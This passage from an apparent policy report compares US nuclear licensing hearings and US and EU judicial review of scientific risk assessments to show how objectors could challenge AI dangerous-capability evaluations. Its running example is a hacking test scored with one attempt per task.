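An objection must also be material to the findings the agency must make before approving the application. The objection about the single attempt meets this test, because more attempts could put the model over the threshold. An objection that 100 tasks are too few might fail it, because it would not change the result.

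She must give the facts or expert opinions that support her and cite the documents she means to rely on. AISI's finding that larger budgets raise scores on hacking tasks would help her. The rule requires a concise statement of her evidence, so she doesn't have to rerun the test or prove her case at this point.

Lastly, she must show a genuine dispute with the applicant by citing the passages she disputes and giving her reasons. If the application leaves out something the law requires, she must identify the gap instead. Suppose the developer had used page 40 of its report to defend the single attempt. An objector who never mentioned that page could lose for that reason alone.

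A contention must meet all six requirements, but none excludes an objection just because it concerns method. A well-supported claim that the method is unsound is as likely to be admitted as a claim that the developer miscalculated the score. The rules are much narrower for a hearing held shortly before a finished plant starts up, where the objector must make a prima facie case that the plant fails criteria already fixed in its license and that the failure would be unsafe.

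### Writing a contention without the data

The objector has to write her contention from the documents available when she files. Under the July text, the parties have to disclose their relevant documents within 30 days after the board agrees to hold a hearing. This timing is tolerable in nuclear cases because most of the application is public and very detailed, so an outsider who hires an engineer can find the page she disagrees with.

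Some of the application is secret for security reasons, but that doesn't automatically prevent objections that depend on the secret material. AI regulators could study how the NRC handles this. A person who needs sensitive information to write a contention can ask for it before she files, under procedures the NRC sets for the case. In a dispute over certain security information, the board can order disclosure to someone who needs to know it, has passed an FBI criminal history check and satisfies the NRC that she is trustworthy. The board can also attach conditions, such as a signed promise not to disclose it.

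An objector can file after the deadline if she shows that her information wasn't available before, that it differs materially from what was, and that she acted promptly once she had it. An objector who learned of the single attempt only when the developer published its results would have a good argument under this rule, but a poor one if the test plan, published months earlier, had mentioned it in an appendix.

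### Why a board can't hear an attack on a rule

Section 2.335 excludes many objections to method that would otherwise meet all six requirements. Under it, no NRC regulation on reactor licensing is "subject to attack by way of discovery, proof, argument, or other means" in a licensing case. Once the NRC has written a method into a regulation, an objector can argue that the company misapplied it but not that the method is unsound.

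The rule on emergency cooling is a classic example. In the early 1970s, objectors repeatedly questioned in licensing cases whether a reactor's backup cooling would work if a pipe broke. The NRC's predecessor held more than a year of public hearings on the general question, then adopted a rule that limited the calculated temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200°F and prescribed much of the calculation. After that, an objector could still argue to a licensing board that a company had made a mistake in calculating a temperature of 2,100°F, but not that the 2,200°F limit was too high or that the prescribed calculation was unreliable.

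An AI regulator could do the same by adopting a rule that one attempt per task is enough. The board would then have to reject the objector's contention that one attempt is too few, even though it would be as specific, material and well supported as before. The rule would not bar her complaint that the grading software rejected 14 correct solutions.

The ban protects only regulations. The NRC's staff also publish extensive guidance on acceptable methods, and a company that follows it will usually satisfy the staff. But guidance doesn't bind a board, so an objector can still argue that a method the staff recommend is unsound.

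An objector can ask for a waiver of a rule only on the ground that, because of special circumstances in the case, applying the rule would not serve the purpose for which the NRC adopted it. Her petition must include an affidavit identifying those circumstances in detail. If the board finds that she hasn't made a prima facie case, it can't hear evidence or argument on the matter. If she has, the board can't grant the waiver itself and must send the question to the NRC's commissioners, who head the agency and may have voted for the rule.

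Such a waiver doesn't help someone who thinks the rule is wrong for everyone. If she objects that one attempt is too few for any model, she hasn't described a special circumstance. She might be able to show one if she had data that this model, unlike those the agency studied, improves sharply when it retries. The more general her objection is, the less likely she is to get a waiver, even though general flaws are more dangerous.

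Section 2.335 expressly allows petitions asking the NRC to change the rule, and the general objection belongs there. The agency can hear from everyone with an interest and fix the problem for every plant at once, whereas separate boards might reach different answers. But a petition doesn't by itself stop the NRC from issuing the license while the petition is pending, and the agency is judging its own earlier work.

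### A hundred settled questions

In April 2026, the NRC moved many questions out of licensing cases in this way. Its rule, *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026), wrote general findings about the environmental effects of new reactors into NRC regulations and took effect on May 26. *NRC Finalizes Generic Environmental Impact Statement for New Nuclear Reactors* (Buffa, Karg and colleagues, 2026) lists the approvals the rule covers, including construction permits, operating licenses and early site permits, which approve a location before the company applies to build there.

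The NRC looked at 119 issues, according to National Law Review's *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). For 100 of them, called Category 1, it found that the effects would be small or beneficial at any plant that meets stated assumptions. It left another 17, called Category 2, for each project to analyze. These include endangered species, the need for the power and the choice of site. The NRC found the science uncertain on the other two, which concern electromagnetic fields, and marked them "not applicable", so it neither made a general finding on them nor listed them among the issues that each project must analyze.

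The assumptions form what the NRC calls envelopes, one for the plant and one for the site. They cover matters such as site size and the plant's water use. For noise, the assumption is a level below 65 decibels. If a company's plant stays below that level and the company knows of no new and significant information about noise, it can cite the regulation in its environmental report instead of analyzing the issue.

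Suppose a neighbor is worried about noise from the plant. If she has an acoustic engineer's report that it will produce 70 decibels, she can argue that it falls outside the envelope. A board can hear that objection because it concerns how the company applied the rule. If she instead accepts the company's estimate of 60 decibels and argues that 60 is harmful, she is challenging the rule itself, and section 2.335 bars that challenge.

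If a new study provides new and significant information about a Category 1 issue, the company must analyze that issue. The NRC, which writes its own environmental statement for each project, must do so if either it or the company identifies such information. The NRC has used generic findings to renew the licenses of old reactors since the 1990s, and its guidance on renewals explains the phrase "new and significant." Information qualifies if it reveals a significant issue that the generic study missed, or if the generic study didn't consider it and it leads to a different conclusion about the size of the effect. A new description of a danger the NRC has already considered doesn't meet either test.

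The neighbor can send her study to the company and the NRC, but if both decide it isn't significant, she will probably need a waiver to raise it at a hearing. The NRC has handled license renewals this way. When Massachusetts tried to present new information about the risk of fire in the pools that hold used fuel at two reactors, the NRC told the state to seek a change in the rule instead. A federal appeals court accepted that approach in *Massachusetts v. United States* (2008). The same reasoning seems to apply to new reactors.

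A waiver requires special circumstances, so her information has to be specific to the site as well as new and significant. A study showing that people sleep badly at 60 decibels would apply to every site in the country, so it would be grounds for a petition to change the rule. Measurements showing that the valley around this site traps sound might be enough for a waiver.

The 100 settled issues include severe accidents as well as minor matters such as noise. The NRC moved severe accidents into Category 1 between the draft and the final version. If the plant fits the envelope, an objector can no longer argue in an ordinary case that the environmental consequences of an accident would be large. She can still file a contention that the company's safety report underestimates the chance of an accident, unless some other rule fixes the method.

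The case for generic findings is strong where plants are alike. Without them, boards would repeatedly hear the same evidence about pumps and cooling towers, and the objectors with the most money would shape the results. The weakness is that people have to object before they know they are affected. Someone who lives near a site that a company chooses in 2029 had little reason to comment on an earlier draft about reactors in general.

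### Hearings on a deadline

On November 3, 2026, the NRC published a final rule that speeds up hearings. It applies to cases the agency announces from December 3 onwards, so no one has yet gone through a hearing under it. *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the proposal the NRC issued in March, explains the reasons for the change. A presidential order of May 2025 requires a decision on a new reactor within 18 months and on a license renewal within a year. The NRC's old hearing timetable would have overrun those limits in most cases, often by a wide margin, and boards sometimes missed even that timetable.

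National Law Review describes three tracks in the final rule.

| Track | Typical applications | When the NRC expects the case to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Permits to build and licenses to run commercial reactors whose designs the NRC hasn't already approved | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Focused | License renewals, most license amendments, early site permits | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Expedited | Small increases in a plant's power and other narrow changes | Under 6 months |

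The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives longer limits of 18 months for standard hearings and 12 months for focused ones. Those figures match the usual schedules for reviewing the whole application, which may explain the difference.

Each case now has a completion date. After that date, the board speeds up certain hearing schedules, and anyone raising a new issue must meet the much stricter standard for reopening a closed record. Boards also have deadlines for ruling on contentions and can extend those deadlines only in extraordinary circumstances.

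The change that matters most for objections to method is that hearings now start earlier. Boards generally used to wait until the staff had finished their review. Under the new rule, the hearing begins "as soon as practicable" after the board admits a contention. According to The Vanguard USA, the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, estimated that the hearing could begin within weeks and said it would finish no later than the staff's technical review.

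An early hearing helps an objector because the board hears her argument before the staff have committed to a conclusion and while the company can still change its analysis fairly cheaply. But she has to argue without the staff's review, which is the closest examination anyone outside the company will make and may turn up the evidence she needs. If the review comes out after the completion date, she will have to reopen the record to use it.

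In the March proposal, the NRC tried to allow for this by scheduling time for two hearings, the second for issues that arise later in the review. It accepted that parties often file new contentions because the company has amended its application. It also wanted to stop people from delaying a license simply by filing a late contention, so it proposed that a late contention shouldn't count as pending until the board found good cause for its lateness.

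### Arguing the merits too early

The NRC dropped one proposal that would have hurt outsiders. The proposal would have let the two sides exchange evidence on whether a contention was correct before the board decided whether to admit it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the company could have attached affidavits and other evidence to its answer, and the objector could then have replied with her own evidence. The NRC thought this would make the later hearing shorter and better focused.

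Such an exchange would have been most unequal in disputes about method. The company's engineers ran the analysis and have the data, while the objector gets the company's documents only after her contention is admitted. In the hacking example, the developer could have submitted a statement from its head of testing that extra attempts make no difference for this model. The objector would have had to answer it without access to the model or the test records. The board might still have admitted her contention, since the formal test for admission was the same, but it would have decided after reading an argument in which only the developer's side was well documented.

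National Law Review reports that the final rule kept the basic standard for admitting a contention but added that an objector must name the legal requirement behind it and state whether she is alleging an omission or an inadequacy. If she complains that a report never considers repeated attempts, the company can usually dispose of the contention by adding a few pages on the subject, and she then has to file a new one to challenge those pages. If she complains that the company's reasons for using one attempt are unsound, adding pages won't by itself end the dispute.

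The new rule also requires less disclosure. The staff no longer have to compile a file of documents for the hearing, and parties can withhold unpublished drafts and certain internal communications. Objectors are therefore less likely to learn whether an engineer once doubted the method.

For some applications, including permits to build a reactor, the law requires a hearing even if nobody objects. These hearings could in principle catch a weak method that no outsider had the money to challenge. The NRC made them less demanding this year. According to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*, the agency rescinded regulations that called for specific environmental findings because it decided that the law doesn't require such detailed findings.

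### No party, no court

An outsider who never becomes a party to the NRC's case usually can't challenge the license in court either. The Supreme Court settled this in June 2025 in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, a dispute over a private company's license to store used nuclear fuel in Texas. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* reports that some challengers had asked to join the NRC's case and been refused, and that the D.C. Circuit had upheld the refusal. Others, including the state of Texas, had commented on the environmental review and written to the NRC with their concerns, but had never asked to become parties.

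The Hobbs Act, which governs appeals from the NRC, lets a "party aggrieved" by a decision go to court. The challengers argued that anyone harmed by the decision was a party, or at least anyone who had taken part in some way, such as by commenting. The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three. It reasoned that Congress must have meant something narrower by "party", because a law passed four years earlier gives similar rights to a "person" aggrieved. The Atomic Energy Act also says that a person becomes a party by asking the NRC for admission and getting it.

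A lower court had allowed the case under an exception for claims that an agency has exceeded its legal powers. The Supreme Court didn't accept that claim, which is the kind a developer would have to make against an export order. As a result, the Court never decided whether the NRC had the power to license the site, although the three dissenting justices thought it did not.

This ruling makes the six requirements much more important. If a board wrongly rejects a methodological objection, the objector can appeal the rejection, but the court will consider only whether the board applied the admission test properly. If she raised the same flaw only in a public comment, she can't appeal the license. She may still be able to challenge a generic rule if she commented while the NRC was drafting it, but she generally has only 60 days after the rule comes out to do so. For the findings on new reactors,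 that period ended in June.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The NRC could settle 100 issues at once because it had decades of experience with reactors and their effects. AI model evaluation has no comparable record and no settled best practice. If an AI agency sorted its questions as the NRC did, many would fall into the same category as electromagnetic fields, where the science was too uncertain for a general finding.

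No agency has yet adopted a rule that sets a method for dangerous-capability evaluations, so a ban like section 2.335 would have no rule to shield from challenge. The danger for now is that officials will treat guidance, or one company's framework, as a settled rule. The NRC at least published a draft and took comments before it ruled out arguments about severe accidents.

The lack of rules also makes objecting harder. The NRC now expects an objector to name the legal requirement behind her contention. Under the same expectation, someone who objects to an evaluation that gives the model only one attempt per task could cite the EU AI Act's duty to use state-of-the-art methods, but in California she would have nothing to cite unless the developer had promised more.

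Models also change much faster than reactors. The NRC licenses a reactor for up to 40 years, so a hearing of about a year takes up a small part of that term. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within months of GPT-6 Astra, and even an expedited hearing on the earlier model might have ended after its successor came out. A fixed method would also become outdated quickly. A noise limit of 65 decibels means the same thing for every reactor, but a token budget that suits one generation of models can be too small for the next. If a rule had fixed the budget, objectors would have no way to argue before a board that it had become too small.

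The rules on standing, which determine who can take part in a hearing, would also need rethinking. The NRC can admit people who live within a certain distance of a reactor. But an AI model could help someone attack a hospital's computers anywhere, so a test based on distance would admit either everybody or nobody.

The six requirements depend much less on mature science, and an AI regulator could adopt most of them now. But they work only if the objector has a detailed document to read. A nuclear objector can cite the page she disputes because the company has to file its full analysis. Under California's law, a developer only has to publish a summary of its risk assessment. If the summary leaves out the number of attempts, an objector may not know that she has anything to object to.

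## How closely do courts examine the science in a risk assessment?

Courts usually apply their most lenient standard of review when someone challenges a regulator's decision on a question of scientific method. American and European judges have explained why in cases about nuclear waste, antibiotics, a white pigment and soybeans. None of those cases involved AI, so applying them to AI is an inference.

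### From a fresh decision to a search for obvious error

Suppose a law required an agency's approval before a frontier model could be released, and the agency accepted the score of 38 out of 100 and allowed the release. The objector sues. After reading the evidence from both sides' experts, the judge thinks it slightly more likely than not that one attempt per task was too few.

The objector wins if the judge decides the matter afresh, which American lawyers call de novo review. But if the judge must accept any decision a reasonable agency could have made, the objector loses, because experts disagree and the agency sided with some of them.

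US courts use two versions of the second approach for most agency decisions. After a formal hearing they look for "substantial evidence", which the Supreme Court has described as more than a "mere scintilla". In other cases they ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". Lawyers argue about the difference, but both tests leave the choice between competing experts largely to the agency. EU courts look for a "manifest error of assessment".

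A judge may apply several standards of review in one case. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means and whether the agency followed the required procedure. They defer more to the agency on facts, and most on predictions and the choice of method. In a model evaluation, a judge can check whether 38 correct answers were counted properly, but choosing the number of attempts takes knowledge of the field, often has more than one defensible answer, and is a choice the legislature gave to the agency. Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, writes that deference is arguably at its peak when an agency deals with scientific and highly technical matters within its expertise.

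If no agency has made a decision, a court has no agency judgment to defer to. In the nonprofits' suit against five developers, a California judge would have to weigh the expert evidence directly if the case reached the question of the tests. In federal court, a judge would also check the experts' methods before admitting their testimony. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), that includes asking whether a method can be tested and how often it gives wrong answers. Courts might therefore examine an evaluation most closely when no regulator has reviewed it.

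### Nuclear waste that never leaks

The best-known American statement on deference to agencies on scientific questions comes from *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to estimate the environmental harm from the waste that each new reactor would produce. It told its licensing boards to assume that no long-lived waste would escape after being sealed underground, and the boards could not reconsider that assumption in individual cases. Nobody had yet built a repository for the waste. The NRC admitted that water might get in after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging, but it thought a repository in a bed of salt would probably contain the waste.

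The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down because it prevented the uncertainty from ever affecting a license. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. It said a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

The Court gave two other, equally important reasons. The NRC had made the assumption for a limited purpose and was studying waste disposal separately. The assumption was also only one figure in a table of otherwise pessimistic ones. For example, the NRC had assumed that all the radioactive gas in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed, so overestimating releases before sealing could offset underestimating them afterward.

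The NRC's staff had also modeled how contaminated water would flow out of a failed repository and found that the consequences would be small. The environmental group that sued didn't dispute that the NRC's assumption was probably correct. Even so, Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, wanted the agency to confront the waste problem openly instead of burying its answer in a table.

The score of 38 has much less to support it, because an inability argument with no safety margin has nothing to offset a weak test. A judge who followed all three of the Court's reasons would ask what made up for the single attempt, but a judge who remembered only the line about the frontiers of science might not.

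### The agency has to give reasons

Eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court ruled against an agency despite its technical expertise, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had dropped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. Manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in nearly all cars, and people could easily detach them, so the agency doubted that the rule would save many lives. The Court held that the agency had acted arbitrarily, because if detachable belts were the problem, it should at least have considered requiring airbags.

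Under *State Farm*, judges can overturn an agency's decision if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to its expertise. Judges also consider only the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision, so its lawyers can't offer new ones in court.

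In the hacking example, the objector would have a good case if the agency's decision didn't mention repeated attempts. She would probably lose if the agency explained in two paragraphs that most targets lock an attacker out after one failure, even if she found five experts who disagreed.

An agency can therefore protect a poor method by explaining it in writing. But someone has to think about the problem to write the explanation, and a judge may be able to see that a written reason is wrong. For example, if the agency wrote that more effort makes no difference to hacking scores while its file contained AISI's finding that larger token budgets raise them, its explanation would contradict its own evidence.

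### Questions of law and questions of scope

For forty years, US judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but the ruling did not reduce their deference to agencies on facts and policy. The Court also accepted that Congress can leave some choices to an agency, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate".

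This gives objectors a reason to present a complaint about method as a question of law. Suppose Congress required developers to test models "under conditions available to an attacker". A judge would decide afresh whether those words cover repeated attempts, which is a legal question, but would defer to the agency on how many attempts a real attacker gets, which is a factual one. If Congress instead told the agency to choose "appropriate" tests, objectors would find it much harder to present their complaint as a legal question.

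In *Seven County* (2025), the Court extended deference to an agency's judgment about how much a study has to cover. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, mainly to carry crude oil. The D.C. Circuit held that the board should have considered the effects of related projects, such as drilling at one end of the line and refining at the other. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court disagreed 8–0, because those projects were separate in time and place from the railway. Five justices joined the majority opinion, which stated the main principle of review in such cases in one word, "Deference", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025).

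The case was about the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't forbid harmful projects. Petersen, Hill and colleagues (2025) describe the ruling as requiring courts to defer substantially to agency expertise in NEPA cases. The ruling may also influence other cases, because the Court relied partly on the ordinary deference agencies receive under the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

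*Seven County* would weaken the objection that the developer tested the wrong risk. An agency that considered only models working alone could argue that it had reasonably limited the scope of its study. The objector could reply that the drilling and refining in that case were other companies' projects, whereas a criminal group using the model as an assistant would be using the product the agency had approved. That difference is real, but the agency would still start with the advantage.

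Perkins Coie notes that a court can send an inadequate study back to the agency while leaving the agency's decision in effect. Even after a successful challenge, the model could therefore stay on the market while the agency reconsidered the number of attempts.

### Objections that come too late for court

Under the rule of issue exhaustion, a court won't consider an objection that nobody raised before the agency. The main source is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 *Vermont Yankee* decision, an earlier round of the nuclear waste dispute that also involved a plant in Michigan. Opponents of that plant had said the agency should consider energy conservation as an alternative, but had done little to develop the point. The Court held that participants in a proceeding must take part in a way that "alerts the agency" to their position.

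The rule gives the agency a chance to fix a mistake before anyone sues. It also gives the judge the agency's answer to review, and it stops an objector from saving her best argument for court. Some statutes impose the rule expressly. The Clean Air Act, for example, limits challenges to objections that someone raised "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period, unless it was impracticable to raise them then.

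In other areas, judges developed the rule themselves and apply it less uniformly. Many will consider an objection that another participant raised. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court suggested that some flaws may be so obvious that nobody needs to point them out.

For an AI evaluation, a comment that "elicitation was inadequate" would probably not preserve the objection about repeated attempts. It would probably be enough to say that the model had one attempt per task, that hackers can try again, and that AISI has found large gains from extra effort. An objector can say this only if the developer discloses the number of attempts in time. In nuclear licensing, *NRC v. Texas* also requires the objector to have become a party to the proceeding, so a comment alone isn't enough.

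### Antibiotics in animal feed

EU courts reached a similar position in a case about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to speed their growth. In 1998 the EU's Council banned it as a feed additive, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people. *Precautionary Principle*, an article on the litigation, notes that Pfizer was the world's only producer of the drug. The EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had examined the Danish evidence behind the ban and found no immediate risk to public health.

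In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer argued that the Council had got the science wrong. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, rejected all of the company's claims, according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment program. The court gave the Council wide discretion on complex scientific questions and looked only for manifest errors, misuse of powers and clear excesses of discretion. It held that the authorities could act before they had conclusive proof of harm, but that a purely hypothetical risk would not justify a ban.

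The Council could disagree with its scientists, but it had to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as theirs. In a companion case about another antibiotic, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the court said authorities could skip the scientific committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances.

A developer challenging an order to withdraw its model would therefore gain little by showing that the Commission's test was uncertain. It would need to show that the test was plainly unreliable, or that the Commission had ignored something important. If the AI Act's scientific panel had disagreed with the Commission, the developer could check whether the Commission had properly answered the panel's reasoning. An objector who thinks the Commission was too lenient faces the same wide discretion, because the Commission may act on uncertain evidence but is rarely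 required to.

### How much room does the dust take up?

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment found in paint, toys and medicines. In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify it as a carcinogen when inhaled. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee supported the weaker classification of suspected carcinogen, and the Commission adopted it for certain fine powders. The committee had relied heavily on one experiment, in which rats that breathed the dust developed lung tumors.

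Lungs can clear some dust, but enough of almost any fine dust will overwhelm them. Tumors in overloaded lungs may therefore be due more to the amount of dust than to the substance. To judge whether the experiment was reliable, the committee had to estimate the volume of dust in the rats' lungs, which it did by dividing the dust's mass by its density.

The committee calculated the dust's volume using the density of the individual particles. But very small particles stick together in clumps with gaps between them, so a clump is less dense than the particles it contains. If the clumps were half empty space, for example, the dust would take up twice the calculated volume. The lungs might therefore have been overloaded even though the calculation put the volume of dust at an acceptable level.

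The objection resembles the one about the single attempt, because both are about whether the test conditions allowed the regulator to draw its conclusion. Nobody disputes that the rats had tumors or that the model solved 38 tasks.

The companies won in the General Court in 2022. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022), the judges found that the Commission had made a manifest error in assessing the study's reliability. They also held that the Commission could classify a substance as a carcinogen only if it had an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer. The Commission itself had said in a note to the classification, quoted in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), that the hazard arises when people inhale enough dust to impair the lungs' ability to clear it.

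France and the Commission appealed. In February 2025 an advocate general, who gives the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it rules, recommended that it overturn the annulment, according to Mondaq. The Court upheld the annulment in August, but found that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself that the committee's density value was inappropriate, because that required a scientific assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium*, 2025). The annulment stood because the committee had failed to take all the relevant factors into account when it assessed the study, since it had not examined how clumping might affect its calculation.

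EU judges can therefore fault an expert body for overlooking a relevant factor, but they can't choose the right density themselves. The two are hard to separate, since a judge needs some view of the science to know that clumping is relevant. The legal scholar Bailleux thinks the Court's distinctions show that it is reluctant to carry out a genuine review for manifest error.

In *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, the campaign group foodwatch calls the ruling a victory for industrial lobbies and accuses them of refusing to give the authorities adequate information about the substance's very small particles. If that is right, companies benefited from a gap in the evidence that they could have helped to fill. AI developers could benefit in the same way, because they hold most of the evidence about their own tests.

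The ruling does not establish that titanium dioxide is safe. The committee could redo its calculation with the clumps included and might reach the same conclusion.

### What an outsider has to show

The titanium dioxide companies could sue because the classification directly affected their products. Campaigners who distrust an approval have a harder time, as three German nonprofits found when they challenged the authorization of Monsanto's genetically modified soybean. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had concluded that the soybean met the legal requirements, and the Commission authorized it for food and animal feed in 2012. The nonprofits asked the Commission to review its decision under an environmental law that allows such organizations to do so. The Commission rejected their request, so they went to court.

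In *TestBioTech and Others v Commission* (2019), the Court of Justice confirmed that the groups needed facts or legal arguments substantial enough to raise "serious doubts" about the Commission's assessment, but didn't have to prove that the soybean was unsafe. They still lost on every ground.

The challengers often lost because they were too vague. They attached a table of scientific papers without explaining in their argument what each one contributed. They complained of statistically significant differences between the modified soybean and an ordinary one without specifying which differences mattered. They also complained that there was no "appropriate" toxicity assessment without describing one.

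The groups couldn't fix these faults in court, because the judges refused to consider grounds or evidence that weren't in the original request to the Commission. At the time, the law gave organizations six weeks to make that request, so they had to build their whole scientific case in that period. The groups had also argued that the lower court in practice made them prove that the soybean was unsafe. In *EU internal review mechanism*, the environmental law charity ClientEarth says it thinks the Court of Justice avoided this issue by reading their arguments too formally.

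They also accused EFSA of departing from its own published guidance. The Court held that they couldn't rely on the guidance, because EFSA had written it to help companies prepare their applications and had made no commitment to outsiders. A court could well also stop an outsider from relying on the EU's code of practice against an AI developer, since the code is a set of voluntary commitments for developers.

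Monsanto had bred the soybean from two modified soybeans that had already undergone safety assessments. EFSA relied partly on those assessments and on a comparison with conventional soybeans. In the dispute over the soybean's toxicity, the Court accepted that the amount of further testing could vary from case to case. AI developers use similar reasoning when they argue that a new model is close enough to one they have already tested.

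The groups' route to court exists only for environmental decisions, so someone who objects to an AI evaluation could not normally use it. To challenge a Commission decision about another company's model, she would generally have to show that the decision concerned her directly and individually, which few members of the public could do. If she could show this, the "serious doubts" test is a reasonable guide to the evidence she would need. The test record, AISI's results and a calculation of how far the score might rise with ten attempts should be enough, without a rerun of the evaluation.

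### The Court's extra power over fines

A developer fined by the Commission can challenge the decision in the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101(5) of the AI Act gives EU judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over decisions that fix a fine. Under EU competition law, which uses the same wording, this power does not allow judges to reconsider everything in a decision.

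Judges first review whether the Commission's decision was lawful. They can annul the decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. They can't replace it with a different decision. In *KME Germany v Commission* (2011), a cartel case, the Court of Justice said that judges must examine the law and the facts in depth and can't use the Commission's discretion as a reason not to.

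Unlimited jurisdiction then lets judges substitute their own view of how large the fine should be. In *Galp Energía España v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice limited this power to setting the amount of the fine. The lower court had used the power to rely on new evidence about what the company knew of a cartel's activities, and the Court of Justice held that the lower court couldn't extend the Commission's findings in this way.

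Suppose the Commission runs the hacking test with ten attempts, gets a score of 59 and fines the developer €15 million for an inadequate evaluation. The developer argues that its cutoff was meant for single attempts. Judges reviewing the infringement finding would probably check whether the Commission had considered that argument, got its facts right and drawn a conclusion that those facts supported. They would be unlikely to decide for themselves how many attempts the developer should have allowed.

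The judges would have more power over the amount of the fine. If the developer had chosen single attempts after a careful internal debate, the judges might uphold the finding of infringement but reduce the fine to €3 million because the fault was less serious. They could also increase the fine, though this is rare. In 2007, EU judges slightly raised a cartel fine on the chemicals company BASF.

The judges' unlimited jurisdiction covers only fines. If the Commission ordered the developer to withdraw the model, judges would review only whether the order was lawful, even though a withdrawal might cost far more than €15 million. A developer could refuse, wait for the resulting fine and contest it, but under unlimited jurisdiction the judges could still change only the fine.

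EU judges do overturn the Commission in other technical fields. Schrepel (2025), in *Mapping Reversals*, found that the Commission lost 24.6% of the antitrust decisions that reached a judgment in the period he studied. This suggests that judicial review is more than a formality in a field that involves complex economics, though it doesn't show how the Commission would do in a dispute about elicitation.

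### The score of 38 in court

The table is a forecast. It assumes that an agency accepted the score of 38 and that the objector has standing and raised each complaint in time.

| Complaint | US review for arbitrariness | EU review of legality | Fresh decision by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tested the wrong risk | Weak if the agency explained what it left out | Good only if the agency overlooked a relevant risk | Depends on the experts |
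| One attempt per task is too few | Good if the agency ignored repeated attempts, weak if it gave a sensible reason | Much the same, with the titanium dioxide ruling in support | Good if attackers can easily retry |
| The grader rejected 14 correct solutions | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| A score of 38 doesn't show that the model is safe | Weak | Weak | Uncertain, unless the law defines acceptable risk |
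| The developer broke its promise of an outside test | Strong only if the law makes the promise binding | Strong only if the law makes the promise binding | Strong if the promise is binding |

The objection about the grading fault does well everywhere because a judge can understand it without choosing between scientific theories, and because the fault moves the score from 38 to 52. An objection that 100 tasks are too few would probably fail everywhere, because it would not change the result.

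If an objector gets only one challenge, the outcome depends almost entirely on what the agency wrote. Under either kind of deferential review, the objector's best strategy is to raise the objection early and in detail, so that the agency has to answer it or visibly ignore it.

### When does an agency deserve deference?

The main argument for deference is that agencies know more about the science than judges do. A specialist who has run hundreds of hacking tests is better placed to choose a token budget than a judge who has a few weeks to learn the subject. If judges chose, courts might set different budgets, and developers wouldn't know which to follow. Deciding how much risk the public should bear is also partly a political choice, and voters have more influence over agencies than over judges.

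Deference doesn't save enough time for AI, although supporters also argue that it speeds up review because a judge can read the agency's file instead of holding a trial with competing experts. Even with deferential review, the titanium dioxide case ended five and a half years after the Commission published the classification. The nuclear waste dispute began with a 1974 rule and ended in the Supreme Court in 1983. Developers now replace models within months, so a judgment about one model's evaluation would mostly affect how the agency treated later models.

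The argument from expertise also holds only if the agency used its expertise on the point in dispute. The NRC had studied what would happen if its repository failed. An AI agency would deserve similar deference if it ran the hacking tasks with one, ten and fifty attempts before accepting the developer's method. If it only confirmed that 38 is less than 50, it would not have made a scientific judgment about the number of attempts, and a judge who deferred to it on that question would in effect be deferring to the developer.

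This could easily happen with AI. SB 53 doesn't require California's officials to decide whether a developer's method is good enough. In the dispute over Fable 5, the Commerce Department didn't publicly explain its technical analysis, although a court would probably never have asked it to, because export controls are exempt from ordinary review.

An agency could reasonably confine itself to specific objections that someone raised in time and that could change the result. This would address the fair concern, raised by defenders of deference, that no agency has time to examine every prompt, tool and grading rule, and that judges who demanded it would bring back the endless objections that limits are meant to prevent. The agency could dismiss the complaint about 100 tasks in a paragraph. The complaint about the single attempt would call for a rerun, which would take little effort.

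## Can the method be settled before the results are reviewed?

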